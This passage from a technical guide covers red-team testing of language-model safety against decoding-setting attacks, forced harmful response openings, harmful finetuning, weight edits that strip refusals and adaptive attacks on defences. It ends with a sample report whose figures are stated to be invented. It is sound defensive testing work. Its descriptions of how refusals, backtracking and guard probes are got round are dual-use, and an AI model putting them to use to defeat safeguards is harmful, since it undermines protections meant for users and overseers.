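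Anyone who holds the weights can also finetune with an ordinary loss, unfreeze every unit and leave out the provider's refusals. The search for safety-critical units can help an attacker, since deleting 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's units removed most of its refusals without any training. Against someone with the weights, the developer can rely only on protection built into the model before release, but the recovery-trained Llama-2 still had an attack success rate of 55.2% after training on 100 harmful examples.

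## Testing against decoding and finetuning attacks

A test result applies only to attackers who have the same access as the tester. A test plan therefore starts with a list of what the attacker can control:

| What the attacker controls | Who usually has this control | What a tester can measure with it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Any user | Refusal under rewording, long conversations and repeated attempts |
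| Earlier turns of the conversation | Developers whose software sends the whole conversation with each request | Refusal after altered replies |
| The opening of the response | Anyone running a downloaded model, and customers of some services | Recovery at different depths and after inserted text |
| Sampling settings | Anyone running a downloaded model, and customers of services that accept them | How much safety depends on the default settings |
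| Token probabilities (reading them) | Anyone running a downloaded model, and customers of services that return them | How close a refusal came to failing |
| Training data | Customers of a finetuning service | How much safety survives finetuning |
| The weights | Anyone with a downloaded copy | Everything above, plus edits to the model and removal of outside checks |

Access to these controls can change quickly. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended writing the opening of Claude's response to fix its format or keep it in character. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 return an error if a request does this. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many companies' models, notes that Fable 5.1 also rejects any temperature or top-p setting other than the default. The rules differ between Anthropic's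 models. Its *Release notes* (2026) refer to requests that change these settings on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which implies that this model still accepts them.

For some accounts and models, Anthropic also returns an error if a caller alters earlier messages but keeps the thinking that the model wrote after them. The caller can still send the altered conversation by removing that thinking.

*Any-Depth Alignment* ran a depth test on Claude Sonnet 4 that outside researchers can't repeat on Fable 5.2, because Fable 5.2 blocks caller-written openings. Blocking them is a sensible defence, but it doesn't make the model better at recovering from harmful text, which can get into a response in other ways, such as through a long conversation. The developer can still run the test, and should do so for this reason.

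### Changing the sampling settings

Huang and colleagues introduced the best-known decoding attack in 2023. They varied the temperature and two rules that limit which tokens the software can pick:

- Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.95 and four other words 0.03, 0.01, 0.006 and 0.004. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only the refusal word, so the model refuses every time. With top-k at 5, all five words stay, and one response in twenty starts some other way. Raising the temperature to 2, with no limit on which words can be chosen, lowers the refusal word's probability to about 0.70. The model is the same in all three cases, so a tester who used only the first setting would miss the other two results.

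*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) notes that nearly all research on jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training) uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, whereas deployed models usually sample. In the paper's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a time-limited search found harmful responses for more than 90% of requests at every top-k setting tried, well above the rate for top-p. This shows that harmful responses remain available among the model's less likely choices. It doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user, because a search can find responses that random sampling would rarely produce.

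A reasonable minimum is to test four decoding settings: the default, greedy decoding, one high temperature, and one top-k setting with top-p turned off. If the provider fixes the settings for everyone, the tester can draw more samples instead.

Sel and colleagues report that a model trained with backtracking and reinforcement learning had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.7% under decoding attacks on HEx-PHI, compared with 54.9% for an undefended model, although the training included no decoding attacks. However, they may have taken the baseline from an older paper that tested a different model. Their undefended figures on HEx-PHI, 54.9% for decoding attacks and 36.5% for GCG, are identical to those that Qi, Panda and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024, while Sel and colleagues' other experiments use Gemma 2 and Llama 3. A tester should always run the undefended version of the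 same model under the same conditions.

### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose each response to a harmful request has a 1% chance of being harmful. A user who asks 50 times has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of getting at least one harmful response, but an attack success rate (ASR) based on one sample per request would be only about 1%.

The average rate isn't enough to calculate the risk, because some requests may get harmful responses more often than others. Suppose two models both have an average ASR of 1%. The first has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response on each attempt at any request. The second always gives a harmful response to one request in a hundred and never to the rest. After 50 attempts at each request, the first model has given at least one harmful response to about 39% of the requests, and the second to only 1%. The tester should therefore report both the average per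 sample and the share of requests with at least one harmful response, as Struppek and colleagues did when they sent each request 115 times.

A test with no successful attacks only puts an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the test can't rule out a rate of up to about 3% with 95% confidence. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

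If the true success rate is 3% per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. A test with no successful attacks in 100 trials therefore does not rule out that the model usually fails against an attacker who keeps trying.

These calculations assume independent trials. Ten samples for each of ten requests make 100 responses, but they provide little evidence about how the model would respond to an eleventh request. Testing more requests is usually more useful than sampling the same ones more often, except when the aim is to measure persistence.

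### Varying the disturbance

The earlier depth and insertion tests found failures at different places in different models, so one forced opening of fixed length is a poor test. The plan should vary three things:

- **Depth.** Harmful text of 0, 5, 25, 100, 500 and 2,500 tokens covers the range where published results change most.
- **Position.** The harmful text can go at the start of the response, in the middle of a refusal, near the end of a refusal or inside a harmless answer.
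- **Number.** After the model recovers, the tester can insert harmful text again, up to three times.

The number of disturbances matters because a model might not recover reliably. If it has an independent 95% chance of recovering from each one, it will recover from three in a row only about 86% of the time. The real figure could be lower if each harmful passage left in the context makes the next recovery harder.

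An ablation by Sel and colleagues supports testing beyond the opening of a response. When they blocked their model from backtracking in the middle of a response but allowed it elsewhere, its attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from 1% to 7%, compared with 18% without any backtracking. Backtracking in the middle therefore provides a substantial part of the protection even when nobody has tampered with the response.

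Tests with harmful requests also need harmless controls. For the shop owner, the tester can insert a paragraph about fake expense reports into an answer on detecting fraud and check that the model finishes the answer. For the novelist, the request stays harmless, but the inserted text turns the scene into instructions. The tester can also insert harmless text into a refusal. If a paragraph about baking bread makes the model abandon its refusal as often as a harmful paragraph does, the model has a general problem with interruptions.

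Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Six depths, four positions, three numbers of disturbances and four sampling settings make 288 combinations, which require 576,000 responses with 200 requests and ten samples per request. Varying one factor at a time requires only 14 conditions and 28,000 responses. The tester can then combine the worst value of each factor, since weaknesses that look small separately may be serious together.

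### Finetuning and testing again

Developers often test safety only on the original model, which *TamperBench* (2026) warns can give too favourable a picture of how well the safeguards last. A finetuning test should cover at least the following:

| What to vary | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|
| Data | General harmless data, one narrow harmless task, a mixture with 10% harmful examples, and all harmful examples |
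| Number of steps | Several saved versions, continuing well beyond the length the defence was designed for |
| Learning rate | Three values and two schedules |
| Method | Training all the weights, and LoRA |
| Random seed | Five runs of each important setting |

After each run, the tester should repeat the plain requests as well as the forced openings at several depths, because plain requests alone may not show that the model has lost the ability to recover from a forced opening.

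Each row of the table can change the conclusion. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two defences meant to survive finetuning. RepNoise pushes a model's hidden states on harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR trains a model against simulated finetuning attacks. The version tested here was meant to keep the model from recovering knowledge about biological weapons, and its developers claimed it could resist up to 5,000 training steps.

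Qi, Wei and colleagues used the released models and mostly kept to the attacks in the original papers. Small changes were enough to reverse the results:

| Change in the test | Earlier result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs with shuffled data, RepNoise | The defence holds | At two of the learning rates, the worst run is about as harmful as the undefended model |
| Five runs with different seeds, TAR | 25% to 45% accuracy on questions about biological weapons | Over 60% in the best run of all three attacks |
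| Standard training software, RepNoise | The attack works in some runs | The attack works consistently |
| A different learning-rate schedule, TAR | The attack sometimes fails | The attack works consistently |
| Questions in the model's usual chat format, first release of TAR | About 25% accuracy | Over 45% accuracy |

Guessing gives 25% on these multiple-choice questions, so the original test of TAR seemed to show that the knowledge was gone. The results with a different question format suggest that much of it was still there. TAR concerns knowledge rather than refusals, so its numbers don't apply to a persistent safety decision, but tests of such a decision can go wrong in the same ways.

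Qi, Wei and colleagues also found a likely reason TAR seemed strong. TAR caused extremely large gradients in the first few training steps, which probably damaged the model before the attack could work. A training schedule with a gentler start largely avoided this. Plotting the training loss would have revealed the problem, since a sudden spike at the start suggests that an attack failed because training was unstable.

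The same study shows why testers should look for side effects outside the subject a defence covers. TAR's second release fixed the weakness with the chat format, but it often answered basic biology questions with nonsense, and its score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. The defence also weakened the model's ordinary refusals, raising the share of harmful responses on HEx-PHI from 4.3% to 18.8%.

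### Training for longer

An attacker who has the weights can also keep training the model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against finetuning on four open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the data three times at three learning rates, and saved 21 versions during training. A judge scored the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 1.

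Scores rose in all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after enough training. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

The results were slightly less uniform than "all 72" suggests. The smallest increase was 0.022, and with the VAA defence, Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. But that model was also much less capable before the attack, averaging 0.425 on four general tests compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, the capability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255 during the attack, so the attacker got a more harmful but less useful model. Measuring only harmfulness would miss both of these differences in capability. Each setting was also run only once, which is a weakness given what Qi, Wei and colleagues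 found about random seeds.

The number of finetuning steps is a poor measure of how much training a defence has survived. A thousand steps cover 64,000 examples at a batch size of 64, but only 8,000 at a batch size of eight. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that attacks are difficult to compare across studies because models, data, batch sizes and other settings differ so much. A report should therefore give the number of examples seen, the learning rate and the result for an undefended model, as well as the number of steps.

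An attacker who has a model's weights can attack it without finetuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used two attacks that need no further training on models protected against harmful finetuning. One forces the opening of the response, and the other edits the model to remove its internal refusal signal. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also argues that testing open models only with finetuning is incomplete. A defence could make a model harder to retrain but leave it as easy to redirect partway through a response as before.

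### Designing the attack for the defence

In adaptive testing, the tester knows how the defence works and designs an attack to get round it. Each kind of defence calls for a different question:

| Defence | Question for an adaptive test |
|---|---|
| Training on recovery examples | Does the model recover from harmful text that differs from the training examples in length, position and style? |
| Probe or guard model | Can harmful text keep its score below the alarm threshold? |
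| Rule that requires several alarms in a row | Can useful harmful text appear in stretches too short to trigger it? |
| Backtracking | Can an attack stop the model from producing the backtracking token? |
| Limits on how far finetuning can change the opening | Can harmful data leave the opening intact and change what follows? |

Defences have often done badly in such tests. Zloczower and colleagues describe a long history of machine learning defences, including recent ones against jailbreaks, that resisted a fixed attack but failed once the attacker adjusted to them. Their own result is a mild case, because they only ran the attack for longer and didn't tailor it to any defence.

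A useful check from earlier work on image classifiers is to plot the attack success rate (ASR) against the effort put into the attack and make sure that doubling the effort doesn't raise it. If the curve is still climbing when the test ends, the final ASR mostly reflects how much effort the tester put in.

Sel and colleagues tested the backtracking defence discussed earlier against a version of GCG that also searches for text that suppresses the backtracking tokens. Its ASR was 4.7% on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI, the same as for ordinary GCG. This is encouraging, but an unchanged rate can also mean that the adaptive attack was weak. The model is much less safe without those tokens, so an attack that suppressed them should have succeeded more often. The search probably failed to suppress them, and a stronger one might succeed. A tester can check for a weak adaptive attack by first confirming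 that it works on a deliberately weakened version of the defence.

A defence that fails an adaptive test may still stop casual attackers or protect a model from accidental damage when it is finetuned on harmless data, but the developer needs to claim no more than that.

### Judging the responses

An ASR also depends on how the tester decides whether a response is harmful. The simplest method, searching for refusal phrases, fails badly on responses that refuse first and comply later. In one experiment by Tian and colleagues, 83 of 110 responses from a finetuned coding model began with a refusal and then turned harmful. A keyword test would have counted all 83 as safe, giving an ASR of at most 25% when the true figure was at least 75%. Li and Kim have urged researchers to stop using keyword tests altogether, which seems right for research on decisions that change partway through a response.

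In Li and Kim's two-stage alternative, GPT-4 re-examines only the outputs that Llama3-Guard flags. It can lower the reported attack success rate by correcting false alarms, but it can't raise the rate by catching harmful outputs that Llama3-Guard missed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and Llama3-Guard flags 40 of them along with 20 safe ones. If GPT-4 clears the 20 safe outputs and confirms the 40 harmful ones, the reported attack success rate is 4%, while the true rate is 5%.

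Li and Kim report that the two-stage results matched those from GPT-4 alone on a test set. This is somewhat reassuring, but a guard may miss more harmful outputs from new attacks or in responses that begin with a refusal. A tester can check by sending the second judge a random sample of the outputs that the first judge passed. The sample needs to be fairly large. In this example, 10 of the 940 unflagged outputs are harmful, so a sample of 100 would contain only about one of them.

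False alarms matter most when the true ASR is low. If 1% of responses are harmful and a judge detects all of them but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the measured ASR is about 3%. Two defences with measured ASRs of 1% and 3% could be equally safe if the judge wrongly flags safe responses from one more often than from the other.

The threshold for a successful attack also varies between studies. Tian and colleagues rate responses from 1 to 5 and count 3 or above as a success. Li and Kim report that Qi, Panda and colleagues count only a 5. If five responses were rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the attack success rate would be 60% under the first threshold and 20% under the second.

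Tian and colleagues' procedure is a good example in other respects. When a response refuses and then continues, the judge scores the continuation. It rates every response three times, and the middle rating counts. The researchers checked a random half of the responses by hand and agreed with the judge on every success and failure. Nonsensical or cut-off responses count as failed attacks but stay in the total. Counting these responses separately also helps, because a defence that makes the model incoherent would otherwise look safe.

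### What to report besides ASR

A test report should give over-refusal rates for both borderline and ordinary requests, because the two can differ widely. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, the guard model Llama-Guard-4-12B wrongly flagged only 1.3% of the alarming but harmless questions in XSTest, but 13.2% of the questions in MMLU, an ordinary test of knowledge. A tester who used only XSTest would have greatly underestimated how often the model flags ordinary questions. Testers should also measure over-refusal separately for long harmless answers.

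A tester should report general ability, or utility, as well. Scores on maths and knowledge tests can reveal serious damage, like TAR's fall on GSM8K, but the tester should also read some long responses for abrupt changes of course.

Two further measures apply to any system that acts partway through a response. The first is the number of harmful tokens that reach the user before the system stops or deletes the text. Two defences could both have an ASR of 2% while one usually releases three harmful tokens and the other 120. The median gives the typical number, and the 95th percentile gives the number in bad cases. The second measure is delay, both before the first visible token and whenever the system corrects itself. Corrections can be slow enough for users to notice. Sel and colleagues estimate that their shorter backtracking format saves 2.5 to 3.5 seconds per correction on a hosted model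 compared with repeating the harmful text.

### A sample report

The following report and all its numbers are invented. It describes an 8-billion-parameter model with recovery training, the ability to backtrack, and a buffer that holds back the latest 32 tokens. The tester used 200 harmful requests, 250 borderline questions and 500 long harmless answers. One language model judged every full response, and people checked a random half of its decisions. The last two columns give the worst result from five finetuning runs for each measure.

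| Measure | Before finetuning | After harmless finetuning | After harmful finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain requests | 0.0% | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| ASR, plain requests, worst of four sampling settings | 1.5% | 2.5% | 23.0% |
| Requests with at least one harmful response in 50 samples | 10.0% | 16.5% | 68.0% |
| ASR, 25-token harmful opening | 1.0% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| ASR, 500-token harmful opening | 3.0% | 38.0% | 74.5% |
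| ASR, three insertions in a refusal | 4.5% | 29.0% | 66.0% |
| ASR, adaptive attack | 17.0% | 35.5% | 81.0% |
| Over-refusal, borderline questions | 7.2% | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| Long harmless answers interrupted | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Score on maths problems | 71.2% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Harmful tokens reaching the user after a 500-token opening, median | 0 | 0 | 430 |
| The same, 95th percentile | 24 | 512 | 512 |
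| Added delay before the first visible token | 0.64 seconds | 0.64 seconds | 0.64 seconds |

The first row alone overstates the model's safety. Its zero comes from 200 trials, so the true rate could still be about 1.5%, and the model complied with one request in ten at least once in 50 samples.

The most important change is in the middle column. After the customer's harmless finetuning, the model still refuses nearly every plain request, but it recovers much less often from a 500-token opening, and the ASR rises from 3% to 38%. A provider offering finetuning could repeat the recovery training after each job or add a check outside the model's weights, then rerun the same tests.

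Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the makers of burglar-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating does not cover longer attacks or better tools. A comparable claim for the invented model would be that, before any finetuning, harmful openings of 500 tokens succeeded on 3% of 200 requests at the default sampling settings. The claim would also include the adaptive attack's 17% success rate and state that it does not cover attackers who can finetune the model or have its weights.
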